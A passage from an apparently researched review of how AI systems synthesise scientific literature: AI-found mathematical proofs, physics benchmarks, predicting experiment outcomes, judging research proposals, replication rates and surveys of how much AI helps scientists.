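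Also on 20 November, Alpöge used an internal Claude model to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which includes the famous conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) lists the hypothesis among dozens of open problems that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved within a few months. The proof is enormous and exists only in Lean, and nobody can yet explain how it works. From a first look, Tao thinks it uses the full power of the Langlands program, a large body of theory linking number theory to other parts of mathematics. If so, the proof is also a synthesis of decades of published work.

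Tao regards solving a problem as only a proxy for understanding it, which affects how much a checked proof is worth. A few days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) wrote that the Navier–Stokes question has little practical importance because engineers and forecasters already know how well their simulations work. Its value lay in the ideas people would develop while solving it. Mathematicians can still recover some of those ideas afterwards. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (Lei and Ren, 2026) rewrites one part of OpenAI's proof in readable form and gives a clearer explanation of the vortex core. Its version of that part alone is longer than OpenAI's whole manuscript.

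### Calculations in theoretical physics

Theoretical physicists also work without laboratories, but their theories are about nature. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 50 unpublished problems from specialists, with answers that are easy to check and hard to guess. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. With access to the web, GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, at an average cost of $2.33 each. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 got 46, and three other models got between 21 and 34. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, but the experts then found errors in their own solutions.

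Many of the problems adapt a published calculation. In one, the solver has to find a paper about a kind of black hole in five dimensions, rework its equations for four dimensions and solve them numerically. This took one of the paper's authors about a day. Two of the weaker models used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged.

Astra still got 46 right without web access, although many problems depend on formulas from specialist papers. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. Such a model can combine findings without searching for them, but this makes it harder for a reader to trace which papers an answer depends on.

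The test graded only final answers, which is a weaker check than Lean provides for a proof. *PHYRD* (2026), another set of physics problems, treats such grading as insufficient because a right number does not show that the argument behind it is valid.

Chandra and colleagues also stress that calculation comes late in research, after physicists have constructed a theory, found a good question to ask of it and turned that question into something they can calculate. In their experience, current agents are poor at picking interesting questions and at switching to an easier one when the first proves too hard, though they have not measured this. The one problem Astra missed gave a curve and asked for an equation that would produce it, which resembles working out a law from data. No other model solved it either, but the problem involved some wordplay, so the failures are weak evidence of a general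 gap.

Even a perfect calculation only establishes what a theory predicts. Another of the 50 problems is to calculate how often axions would turn into light inside a solid. Axions are hypothetical particles, and the calculated rate can be right even if they don't exist. Only observation can show whether axions exist, just as it showed which of Le Verrier's two predicted planets was real.

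## Predicting the results of experiments nobody has run

Most scientific research eventually requires an experiment, which is usually the slow and expensive part. If a model could predict results from the literature, researchers could skip many experiments. The model would be useful even if it were sometimes wrong, as long as it picked experiments better than a laboratory's own staff do. Most tests of such predictions come from AI research, where an experiment often means running code for a few weeks rather than treating patients for a few years.

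### Research ideas before and after testing

In 2024 Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford University collected research ideas from 49 specialists in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text. They also had a system based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet write ideas on the same topics. Other specialists judged the ideas without knowing their source and rated the AI's as significantly more novel.

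In the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out the ideas. Each chose preferred topics and received a random idea on one of them. Of the 43 ideas, 24 came from the AI and 19 from people. The researchers could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. They spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote short papers on the results. Another 58 specialists then reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

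| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before and after testing | AI ideas, before and after testing |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 and 4.9 | 5.8 and 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 and 4.5 | 5.7 and 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 and 4.8 | 6.0 and 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 and 4.0 | 5.4 and 3.4 |

The AI ideas led on all four measures before testing and trailed on all four afterwards. Their scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every measure. The human ideas' final lead is less certain, because it is not significant when each idea counts once (p = 0.175 for the overall score). It becomes significant when each of the 181 reviews counts separately, but four or five reviews of the same project are not independent evidence about whether people or AI produce better ideas. The study therefore shows that the AI ideas lost their early lead when tested, but it does not establish that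 people have better ideas.

Reviewers had been impressed by some of the AI ideas because they proposed experiments that turned out to be too expensive to run. One idea was to recruit native speakers and cultural experts to judge a model's answers, which a reviewer called a possible major contribution. The researcher who carried out the project used a language model as the judge instead, and a later reviewer listed that as a weakness. Researchers replaced human evaluation in this way for six AI ideas and no human ideas, but leaving out those six does not change the result.

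Most of the drop seems to come from reviewers seeing the results. Before testing, they often assumed that a method would work. One wrote that an idea's value was "entirely dependent on how the experiments turn out". Afterwards, they saw small improvements, missing comparisons and high computing costs. The researchers with AI ideas also spent less time on them than the other group spent on theirs, 94 hours compared with 113, though reviewers rated the two groups' code about equally.

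All the ideas were about prompting, meaning ways of wording instructions to a language model, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to current systems. The finding about human judges is more likely to last. Reviewers' scores before testing were mostly only weakly correlated with the scores after it, and for excitement about AI ideas the correlation was moderately negative. FutureHouse tuned Robin's ranking of drugs to match expert preferences. If biology experts are no better than NLP experts at judging ideas before they are tested, that tuning did little to help Robin find drugs that work.

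### Choosing the true result or the better method

In 2024, Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues tested more directly whether language models can predict results. They took abstracts of neuroscience papers and made second versions with the same background and methods but altered results. Language models picked the real version 81% of the time on average, compared with 63% for neuroscientists.

Spotting an altered result in an abstract is easier than predicting a result from scratch, because the altered result may fit badly with the rest of the abstract. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, note that even a small model, Llama-2-7B, scored over 80% on this task after extra training. They set a harder task, in which their system received descriptions of two AI methods with all results removed and had to predict which would do better on a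 set of standard tests.

The system first searches for papers on similar methods, summarises each in full and discards the irrelevant ones. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then predicts which method will perform best. Wen and colleagues had fine-tuned this model (trained it further) on 6,000 earlier comparisons from published papers.

| Pairs of ideas | Number of pairs | System correct | Experts correct |
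|---|---|---|---|
| Published, from several branches of AI | 1,585 | 77.0% | Not tested |
| Published, NLP only | 45 | 64.4% | 48.9% |
| Unpublished ideas compared with existing methods | 33 | 63.6% | Not tested |

The expert figure is the majority vote of five researchers per pair, who took about nine minutes each. The best researcher on each topic, picked after the results were known, scored 60.0%. The system beat the majority vote by only seven pairs out of 45, which could easily be luck.

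The unpublished ideas came from the Stanford study, so nobody could have seen the results. The system got 21 of the 33 pairs right, but random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. Each pair compares a new idea with an existing method, so always picking the existing method might also do well. If the existing method won 21 times, that rule would match the system's score. The system's 77% score on published pairs is the stronger evidence.

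Fine-tuning accounts for most of that. Without it, GPT-4.1 scored 52% even with the search results. Reading papers also helped, but only when the system read them in full. On a sample of 600 pairs, summaries of full papers raised the untuned GPT-4.1's accuracy from 42% to 53%, while abstracts lowered it to 39%.

Wen and colleagues' scoring may hide some skill in the models without fine-tuning, which they describe as no better than random guessing. They asked about each pair twice, in both orders, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. Separate random guesses for each order would therefore score 25%, not 50%. If GPT-4.1 had given inconsistent answers on 30% of the pairs, its 52% score would mean it was right on 74% of the rest.

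Later work supports the value of fine-tuning. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small fine-tuned models predict winners at least as well as the leading general models. It uses results from public leaderboards and does not test whether the predictions help anyone choose what to work on.

### Agreement with experts on safety proposals

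Many research proposals have no leaderboard. In August 2026, Anthropic published *TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton, which tests whether models can judge such proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 AI safety research proposals for the test, and ten researchers in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores.

At first, when one researcher preferred one proposal to another, colleagues shared that preference only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% for preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after discussion. Baig and colleagues built the final test from 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other. They estimate that other experienced researchers would pick the higher-scored proposal 77% of the time.

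The best of 19 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, picked it 60% of the time, and the rest were within the range expected from guessing. Even the 60% is weak evidence of skill, because if all 19 models guessed independently, at least one would score that high about half the time. But Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% as it did more reasoning, and it improved by a similar amount in a second version of the test, where it scored proposals one at a time. None of the other four models that Baig and colleagues tested this way improved in both versions.

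Some of the errors had little to do with research judgement. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points, but this was tested on only 18 pairs. A commenter on *TASTE* objected that people and models both had too little to work with, since the researchers spent roughly ten minutes on each proposal and the models could not search the web. By comparison, human experts in *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well people and models plan experiments, had 4 to 16 hours to study the field before they began.

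TASTE scores measure agreement with researchers, and nobody carried out the proposals. The Stanford study found that experts' early ratings are a poor guide to how projects turn out, so a model's judgments may sometimes be right when they differ from the experts'. Baig and colleagues also studied why the researchers disagreed. An experiment could settle the roughly 23% of disagreements that came from different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would work in new settings, but not the 21% that came from differences over how much importance, feasibility and novelty should count.

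### Matching hypotheses with later papers

Other tests have models propose ideas and then look for them in later papers. This is also time-slicing, but it tests full hypotheses instead of pairs of terms. *Continuous Knowledge Metabolism* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests a system on 50 topics in machine learning. The system reads up to 48 older papers on a topic and takes notes, then updates the notes with new papers two months at a time. After each update, it proposes about three hypotheses. A model from a different company compares these with papers published after the period and scores their similarity from 1 to 10. A score of 6 counts as a match.

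The system had at least one match on 36 of the 50 topics (72%), but it made about 17 guesses per topic, and only 5.8% of all its guesses matched. If each guess had an independent 5.8% chance of matching, at least one would match on 64% of topics, so the 72% is mostly a result of guessing many times. A simpler method that put all the papers into a single prompt matched on 3.0% of its guesses, roughly half the system's rate.

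In one match, the system combined ideas from four earlier papers to propose a way to make a common method of training chatbots on human ratings more stable. Fifteen months later, other researchers published a method with similar components. Tao and colleagues call such hypotheses "validated", but a match only proves that somebody later worked on a similar idea. This is the same kind of evidence as a mention in a later paper, although it is stronger than two terms appearing together, because the judge also compares the problem, the method and the expected result. Confirming the hypothesis would require checking whether the new method was more stable and whether the proposed components were the reason.

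Matching hypotheses against later papers also penalises originality. Tao and colleagues built a second version of the system that tracked how each field was changing. A model judge rated its hypotheses as more original, but only 1.4% of them matched. They may have been worse than the first version's, or researchers may not have reached them yet. Hypotheses based on several papers with similar conclusions matched 3.8% of the time, compared with 0.8% for those based on contradictory findings. The system did best where a field was already moving in an obvious direction, which is probably where an extra suggestion is least useful.

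*GIANTS* (He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives the model more help by providing summaries of two papers and asking it to predict the main idea of a later paper that builds on both. On a 10-point scale of similarity to the real idea, the small open model Qwen3-4B averaged 4.75, which means it usually found the right topic but missed the main contribution. Google's much larger Gemini 3 Pro scored about the same. Training the small model on the task raised its score to 34% above Gemini's.

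This task is easier than real research because the papers were paired in hindsight. He-Yueya and colleagues started from the later paper and worked backwards to the two it had combined, so the model did not have to discover that these two belonged together. For Swanson, finding the right pair of literatures was the hard part. Even when given the right pair, the leading general models mostly missed the later paper's idea. Co-Scientist had similar help in Google's phage test, which included a list of relevant papers.

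### Leaked answers

All these tests can overstate a model's ability to predict results if its training data include the answers. Suppose a model has memorised the results for 40% of the pairs in a test and guesses on the rest. It would score 70% on the test but only 50%, the same as chance, on experiments that nobody has run.

Testing on papers from after a model's training cutoff prevents this, provided the cutoff applies to all of its training. He-Yueya and colleagues fine-tuned their model on papers from before July 2023 and tested it on later ones. But the original Qwen3-4B and Gemini 3 Pro both came out in 2025, so their general training could have included many of the test papers. Their low scores suggest that any such exposure did not help them much.

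Wen and colleagues guarded against leaks more carefully. At least one idea in every test pair dates from after GPT-4.1's June 2024 cutoff, and their search tool returned only earlier papers. If leaks had produced the 77% accuracy, it should have fallen sharply on unpublished ideas. Accuracy was about 64% on both the unpublished ideas and published NLP ideas, so the lower figure may just mean that NLP ideas are hard to judge.

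Memorisation is hard to prove, because a model that gives the right answer may have remembered it or worked it out. In a discussion of *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research*, a commenter complained that it listed Claude Haiku 4.5 as having memorised a paper that appeared two months after the model's release. A model with a low score may still have remembered some of the answers.

The test itself can also give away answers, for example if the better option usually comes first or has a longer description. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (2026) reports that two trivial rules scored 95.6% and 91.2% on its first set of expert judgements. Wen and colleagues looked for such shortcuts by adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas, but this did not mislead their system. They also had a language model suggest patterns that the system might rely on,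 such as a preference for specialised methods, and tested 289 of them. On average, the system was right on 81% of the pairs that fitted a pattern and 69% of those that did not. It therefore relies on such patterns to some extent, but they don't explain most of its accuracy.

### How many experiments a predictor could save

Suppose a team has 100 pairs of ideas, each idea takes one run to test, and a model picks the better idea in a pair 75% of the time.

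| What the team tests | Runs | Better ideas tested | Better ideas discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both ideas in every pair | 200 | 100 | 0 |
| The model's choice | 100 | 75 | 25 |
| One idea at random | 100 | 50 | 50 |

Testing only the model's pick from each pair halves the number of runs, but so would testing one idea from each pair at random. A fairer comparison is with the fewest runs needed to test 75 of the better ideas without the model. The team could test both ideas in 50 of the pairs and a random one in each of the other 50, which takes 150 runs. The model needs 100, so it saves a third. At 64% accuracy, roughly what Wen and colleagues' system achieved on NLP ideas, the same calculation gives a saving of 22%.

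But the team also discards 25 of the better ideas and never finds out which, because it didn't test the alternatives. It would have to test both ideas in some pairs to learn whether the model is still right 75% of the time.

Errors add up when the model has to choose from a longer list. To pick one idea out of eight, it could run a knockout tournament, in which the best idea has to win three comparisons. If each comparison is independently right 75% of the time, the best idea wins the tournament 42% of the time. A random pick would find it 12.5% of the time, so the model helps a lot but still discards the best idea more often than not. Testing both finalists raises the chance of including the best idea to 56% but requires a second experiment. In practice, accuracy would vary between comparisons, since the best idea should beat a poor one easily but may be hard to tell from the second best.

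The discarded ideas may also be unusually valuable. A model trained on past results should do best on ideas that succeed for familiar reasons, and the lower accuracy on pairs that broke the usual patterns suggests that it does. If a field owes most of its progress to a few surprising successes, a team that discards a quarter of its better ideas could lose much more than a quarter of their value.

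## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table below compares the main cases. Its third column gives the numbers of candidates proposed, tested and confirmed.

| Case | What was already in print | Proposed, tested, confirmed | Kind of test | Who chose what to test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish oil for Raynaud's | Effects of fish oil on blood, and blood changes in Raynaud's | 1, 1, partly | One controlled trial of 32 patients | Doctors, probably without Swanson's help |
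| Magnesium for migraine | Eleven indirect links and a few direct reports | 1, 1, disputed | Controlled trials with mixed results | Doctors |
| Streptokinase for heart attacks | Trials of the drug itself | 1, 1, 1 | Large controlled trials | Doctors, before anyone pooled the trials |
| Proteins altered in ALS | 11 known ALS proteins | 10, 8, 5 | Tissue from patients | Watson's ranking, minus two known proteins |
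| Thermoelectric materials, 2009 list | Abstracts on inorganic materials | 5, 3, 1 | Later papers | Other researchers |
| Baricitinib for COVID-19 | The drug's effects on inflammation and on AAK1 | 1 (from a list of 16), 1, 1 | Large controlled trials | BenevolentAI's staff, then trial investigators |
| Co-Scientist on leukaemia | Evidence for some of the drugs | 30, 5, 3 | Cell lines | Oncologists |
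| Co-Scientist on liver scarring | Animal experiments with vorinostat | 3, 3, 2 | Organoids | Peltz's team |
| Co-Scientist on phages | Most of the mechanism | 5, 1, 1 | Experiments already finished | Scientists who knew the answer |
| Robin, first round | The effect of Y-27632 on phagocytosis | 30, 5 or 10, 1 | A cell line | Robin's ranking |
| GPT-6 Astra on Erdős problems | Definitions and earlier theorems | 68, 68, 2 | Proofs checked in Lean | Bloom, who fixed the list in advance |
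| AI-written ideas in language processing | Earlier papers on prompting | 24, 24, no count | Experiments in code, scored by reviewers | Chance, within each researcher's preferred topics |

In every case, a person had already chosen the disease, the material property or the mathematical problem. The cases differ most in how demanding their tests were. Only streptokinase and baricitinib have clearly reduced deaths in large trials, while the leukaemia drugs and Robin's first success have worked only in laboratory cells.

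### Why the hit rates cannot be averaged

Together, the laboratory tests on ALS, leukaemia, liver scarring and Robin's first five drugs had 11 successes in 21, or 52%. Adding the Erdős problems lowers the rate to 13 in 89, or 15%. Neither average means much, because the researchers chose their candidates in different ways and judged them by different standards.

In the leukaemia test, oncologists picked five of Co-Scientist's 30 drugs, favouring those that act on several processes known to matter in the disease. Three of the five worked. Nobody tested the other 25, so the hit rate of the full list could be anywhere from 3 in 30 (10%) to 28 in 30 (93%). If the oncologists were good at spotting weak candidates, the full list's rate is below the 60% for the five they picked.

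A second leukaemia test is more informative about new ideas. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, asked the system for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against the disease. Experts picked three, and one, KIRA6, worked. One in three is lower than the first test's three in five, as one would expect for less obvious candidates, but with only eight drugs in total the difference could easily be due to chance.

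The same drug can also pass one test and fail another. Binimetinib, one of the three successes in the first test, slowed the growth of three of the four leukaemia cell lines at very low concentrations, but it had already done little on its own in a mid-stage trial in patients with relapsed leukaemia. Whether KIRA6 succeeded depended on the cell line. It halved the growth of one leukaemia line at 10 nanomolar, a useful margin below the 180 nanomolar needed to do the same to non-cancerous control cells. Two other leukaemia lines needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so a dose high enough to affect them would also harm the control cells.

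Unpublished failures distort the record further. Suppose 20 teams each test five drugs, and 20% of the drugs work. On average, about one team will see three or more successes by luck. If only that team publishes, readers will see a hit rate of at least 60%.

*How Much New Knowledge is Hidden in Scientific Text?* describes a bias in the opposite direction. Someone with a method that reliably found new drugs would earn more by patenting the drugs than by publishing the method, so the best methods may be secret, just as traders keep profitable strategies to themselves. Outsiders can't check this, but BenevolentAI's record is some evidence against it. The company stood to profit from using its method privately, yet its own leading drug failed.

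Two rows of the table avoid most of this selection. The Stanford researchers received AI-written ideas at random, and the models in Adamczewski and Bloom's test had to try all 68 problems. These two rows also have some of the least impressive results. This is partly because Bloom picked hard problems, but the contrast suggests that the other rows would look worse if somebody had tested every candidate.

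### Published findings that do not replicate

Literature synthesis also depends on whether the published findings are true, which researchers can check by repeating studies with new data. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports such tests of 274 claims from 164 papers, done as part of SCORE, a seven-year project on the social sciences.

The table below compares that result with those of other projects. The psychology and economics figures come from *Meta-regression to explain shrinkage and heterogeneity in large-scale replication projects*, and Zimmer (2026) reported the cancer biology figure in the New York Times. The last two figures come from *Estimating the Replicability of Sports and Exercise Science Research* and *Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science*.

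| Field | Share that replicated |
|---|---|
| Experimental economics (18 studies) | 61% |
| Social and behavioural sciences (164 papers) | 49% |
| Cancer biology (50 experiments) | Under half |
| Psychology (100 studies) | 36% |
| Sports and exercise science | 28% |
| Brazilian biomedical science (47 experiments) | 15–45%, depending on the criterion |

The ranking of fields is uncertain. With only 18 studies, for example, the true rate in economics could be from about 36% to 83%. The criterion for success can matter as much as the field. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* reports success rates from 28.6% to 74.8% for the SCORE replications, depending on which of 13 scoring methods is used.

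A failed replication doesn't prove the original finding was wrong. Jones (2026), in *Score*, reports the SCORE researchers' explanation that authors often fail to report exactly what they did, and that a slightly different procedure can legitimately give a different result. Such omissions are nearly as bad as errors for someone linking findings, because a result that depends on unstated conditions may not hold in the new setting.

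A study can be right about the direction of an effect but exaggerate its size. In the Brazilian project, effects were typically 60% larger in the original experiments than in the replications. A drug that looks just strong enough to work at a safe dose may therefore be too weak, even if every paper was right about what it does.

Better judgement about which papers to trust would help. Zimmer reports that SCORE began partly because an official at DARPA, the US military's research agency, wondered whether AI could predict a study's trustworthiness. But scientists first had to collect far more replications for such a system to learn from.

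### How errors multiply along a chain

Suppose the published links from A to B and from B to C each have an 80% chance of being true. If they are independent, both are true 64% of the time. Even then, the effect may not carry through from A to C. If it does in 30% of the cases where both links are true, the hypothesis that A affects C is right 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.3 ≈ 19% of the time.

If each link has only a 50% chance of being true, which is closer to many of the replication rates above, the result is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 8%. A laboratory would then need about 13 tests per success instead of five. Repeating the two original experiments first could be worthwhile if the final test is a clinical trial, but probably not if it is a quick test on cells.

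A hypothesis can also be right for the wrong reason, as the one about baricitinib probably was. Suppose that 2% of randomly chosen substances work, and that a proposed substance has the same 2% chance when one of the links behind it is false. The chances of success then rise slightly, to about 20% with the better papers and 9% with the worse ones, or 10 and 4.5 times the random rate. Even unreliable papers can therefore be a much better guide than picking at random, if somebody can afford the failed tests.

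The 30% in this example is a guess, and the true figure will vary a lot between subjects. Kosmos's syntheses were less accurate than its statements from data or papers alone, which also suggests that combining findings adds errors.

### Missing failures and unwritten know-how

The chain calculation assumes that nobody has tested the hypothesis, but a scientist may already have noticed a link that a program identifies as promising. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a laboratory has already tested the hypothesis, and that laboratories publish 90% of their successes and 20% of their failures. If the literature contains no such test, the chance that the hypothesis is right falls from 19% to about 13%, because any unpublished test probably failed.

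Gottweis and colleagues say Co-Scientist is limited by a lack of negative results and by its reliance on open-access papers, so it can miss important work behind paywalls. Even published failures don't always help. After binimetinib had poor results in a trial in relapsed leukaemia, Co-Scientist sensibly proposed giving it to newly diagnosed patients instead. But in a separate analysis, the system recommended binimetinib for frail patients who had already had many treatments, because the drug interacts less with their other medicines. These patients resemble the ones the drug had helped little.

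Papers also leave out practical details that scientists learn by doing the work. Robin can outline an experiment, but Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that it can't yet write instructions precise enough for a laboratory to follow. Analysing the results takes know-how too, because somebody had to decide which readings in the eye cell tests came from single living cells and which came from debris, and specialists differ on such choices. Finch, the part of Robin that analyses data, can reach different results from the same data on different runs. Robin can run Finch ten times and look for a consensus, but Finch still relies heavily on instructions written by specialists.

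### Dwarkesh Patel's question

Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh’s Question* quotes Dwarkesh Patel's question in full. Patel observed that language models had memorised almost everything people have written, yet had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". He argued that a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would notice that two things cause the same symptom and see a possible cure.

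The premise is out of date because AI systems have now proved famous theorems. It is still worth asking why they made so few connections before 2025 and why most of their clear successes since then have been in mathematics.

The blog post repeats its author's 2023 joke that the models had probably made discoveries and "we just haven't asked them", though the author has since become less sure. Some later cases support the idea. ChatGPT found lost solutions to Erdős problems once mathematicians asked for them, and Co-Scientist suggested vorinostat in response to a single prompt. But Gwern Branwen's essay *LLM Daydreaming* points out that tens of millions of people had used chatbots seriously without a major breakthrough. In the phage test, several other language models failed to find the answer even when given the question.

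Gwern's explanation is that a model works only when somebody gives it a task, while a person's brain keeps combining memories in the background. A model also doesn't learn from what it has just worked out. Gwern proposes a program that repeatedly picks two facts at random and asks a model to connect them. A second model grades the results, and the program stores the best ones to combine with other facts later. Since nearly all pairs are useless, Gwern guesses that this could cost up to 20 times as much as ordinary use.

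None of the successes described here came from such an undirected search. Co-Scientist also recombines ideas, but always for a goal that a scientist has set, and OpenAI's 10,000 agents were all working on one problem. The inability to learn hasn't prevented success either. Kosmos keeps a shared record of its findings, so its agents can build on one another's work during a run even though the underlying model stays the same. These systems are consistent with blogger Sean Goedecke's suggestion that models might just need better software around them to develop ideas.

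Gwern is probably right that discoveries take much more computation than ordinary answers. Across 203 research goals, the hypotheses that Co-Scientist produced late in a run had higher ratings than its early ones, but Co-Scientist rated the hypotheses itself. When experts ranked proposals from four AI systems on 11 goals, Co-Scientist had the best average rank, but at 2.36 it was hardly better than the 2.5 expected if the experts had no preference.

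An undirected search would depend even more on its judge. Suppose one random pair of facts in a million leads to a valuable idea, and the judge accepts 90% of good ideas and 1% of bad ones. It will then accept about 11,000 bad ideas for every good one. Such a search could work in mathematics, where Lean rejects every invalid proof, but in biology somebody would have to test all those ideas in a laboratory.

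Another possibility is that few good connections are left, or that people already know most of them. Several of the medical cases fit this. Other researchers had already tested vorinostat on liver scarring, a 2023 paper contained most of the phage answer, and some of Robin's proposals were drugs that doctors already prescribed. *How Much New Knowledge is Hidden in Scientific Text?* adds that training teaches language models to produce likely text, and a new insight is by definition unlikely.

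On the other side, Ghareeb and colleagues list drugs whose second use came long after the main insight behind it was published, including ketamine after 22 years and the schizophrenia drug KarXT after 13. These delays are weaker evidence than they seem, because they may include years of trials and fundraising after somebody had noticed the connection. The results in mathematics are stronger evidence. Nobody had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis until a model found one, apparently by relying on decades of published theory. There were clearly still connections to find in that field, and the model's tendency to produce likely text did not prevent it from finding a new one.

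The last explanation is that models lacked a way to test their ideas. Goedecke considered the version in which models need to do physical experiments, and reasonably objected that this could not explain their lack of progress in mathematics. Since then, models have advanced fastest in mathematics, where they need no experiments, so the comparison now supports the explanation. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025) had already noted that AI's best-known scientific achievements, such as predicting how proteins fold, involved well-understood computational problems.

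A lack of tests best explains the difference between fields, but it doesn't explain the timing. Mathematicians already had Lean in 2023, but the models of the time were not good enough to use it for famous problems. In biology, better models alone may not make confirmed discoveries common. For example, some of the proposed links between leukaemia and the 25 untested drugs may be correct, but nobody can count them as discoveries until they are tested.

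### Why some cases went further than others

How easily a result could be checked made the biggest difference. OpenAI's agents verified their Navier–Stokes proof in Lean within a day of finding it. Drug trials take longer, but baricitinib was an unusually easy drug to test because regulators had already approved it for arthritis, hospitals were full of COVID-19 patients, and investigators could count deaths after 28 days. Macular degeneration destroys sight over years, so a trial of ripasudil would take much longer.

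The reliability of the sources mattered too. BenevolentAI had evidence from arthritis patients that baricitinib reduces inflammation, which is probably why the drug succeeded, but it had only laboratory evidence for the antiviral effect. The early trials of streptokinase gave more direct evidence, since they measured deaths in the kind of patients who would receive the drug.

People also improved the odds by asking a good question. Peltz, who gave Co-Scientist a narrow prompt, told Dolan that scientists usually need several exchanges with an AI to define the question well. Robin received only the name of a disease and sometimes proposed drugs that doctors already used for it. The two systems also search and rank ideas differently, so the difference in their results may not come from the prompts alone.

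A dozen cases, many of them famous because they succeeded, can't show how much each of these conditions contributes. Easy checking can also partly make up for the other two, because researchers then lose little by trying ideas that rest on doubtful papers or a poorly chosen question.

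## How much literature synthesis helps scientists and novices

Uplift is how much more a person or team achieves with AI than without it. Scientists can already do their own work, so AI mostly saves them time. Novices might gain more, because a language model can gather what experts have published, explain it and answer questions about it. If that lets untrained people do expert work, it will help students and small laboratories, but it could also help someone who wants to misuse biology.

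### What scientists report

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half used AI every day. They said it saved them an average of almost seven hours a week, about 15% of a 45-hour week, and that they spent most of that time on more research.

About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, compared with about 25% who said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments and data collection. We would expect this if AI speeds up reading and thinking but not testing. But a survey can't show that AI caused the backlogs, which would also grow if laboratories had less money for experiments.

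The seven hours are a weak measure of uplift, because each scientist guessed how long the same work would have taken without AI. The scientists also came from online panels, which may attract frequent AI users, as Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. Codreanu told Hall that 89% of those who save time spend more than a tenth of that time checking the AI's output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. If the scientists left checking out of their estimates, someone who spends a quarter of the seven hours on it saves a little over five hours.

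An average can also hide large differences between people. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) found that 9% of American workers account for more than half of the hours workers say AI saves them. Time savings may be similarly uneven among scientists. If three in ten scientists saved 18 hours a week and the rest saved two, the average would be 6.8 hours, but a typical scientist would save only two.

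Not all of the saved time comes from literature synthesis. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026) reports that reading and learning made up more than 35% of scientific requests to ChatGPT in June and July 2026, writing and communication more than 30%, and coming up with ideas or hypotheses about 7%. Scientists therefore seem to use ChatGPT much more to find and understand published work than to look for new links in it. But the number of requests doesn't measure their value, since one good hypothesis may be worth more than many summaries.

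*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study for OpenAI, examined the messages of 1,819 academic scientists. When the scientists were exploring possible directions, they often asked ChatGPT what to investigate. Once they were working on a specific question, they usually supplied the idea themselves and asked for help refining or evaluating it. In an accompanying survey, 98% of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, though most of them had reason to like the product. Other scientists are less enthusiastic. In a 2025 survey cited by Issues in Science and Technology (2026), only 22% of American researchers thought AI would improve the quality of their work.

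### Measured effects on scientists' output

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) used publication records, which don't depend on guessed savings. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, they found that AI tools increase individual scientists' impact but narrow the focus of science as a whole. Impact may be higher partly because early adopters were already more productive. The narrower focus fits Codreanu and colleagues' survey, in which scientists reported a shift towards safer questions.

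Random assignment better separates the effect of AI from the habits of the people who choose to use it. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small randomised pilot on AI research by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. People with a newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with an older one, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot compared two models, so it doesn't show how much either helps compared with no AI.

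Nobody seems to have run a randomized trial of whether AI increases the number of confirmed discoveries, and it would have to be very large. Suppose laboratories average 0.8 discoveries a year and AI raises this by 20%, to 0.96. If discoveries arrive at random, a one-year trial would need about 540 laboratories in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. So researchers measure hours and papers, which don't show whether science is producing more results that hold up.

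### Novices in the laboratory

Trials with novices are more practical because investigators can set a task whose correct result they already know. The largest is by Active Site, a non-profit that tests how much AI helps people with biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

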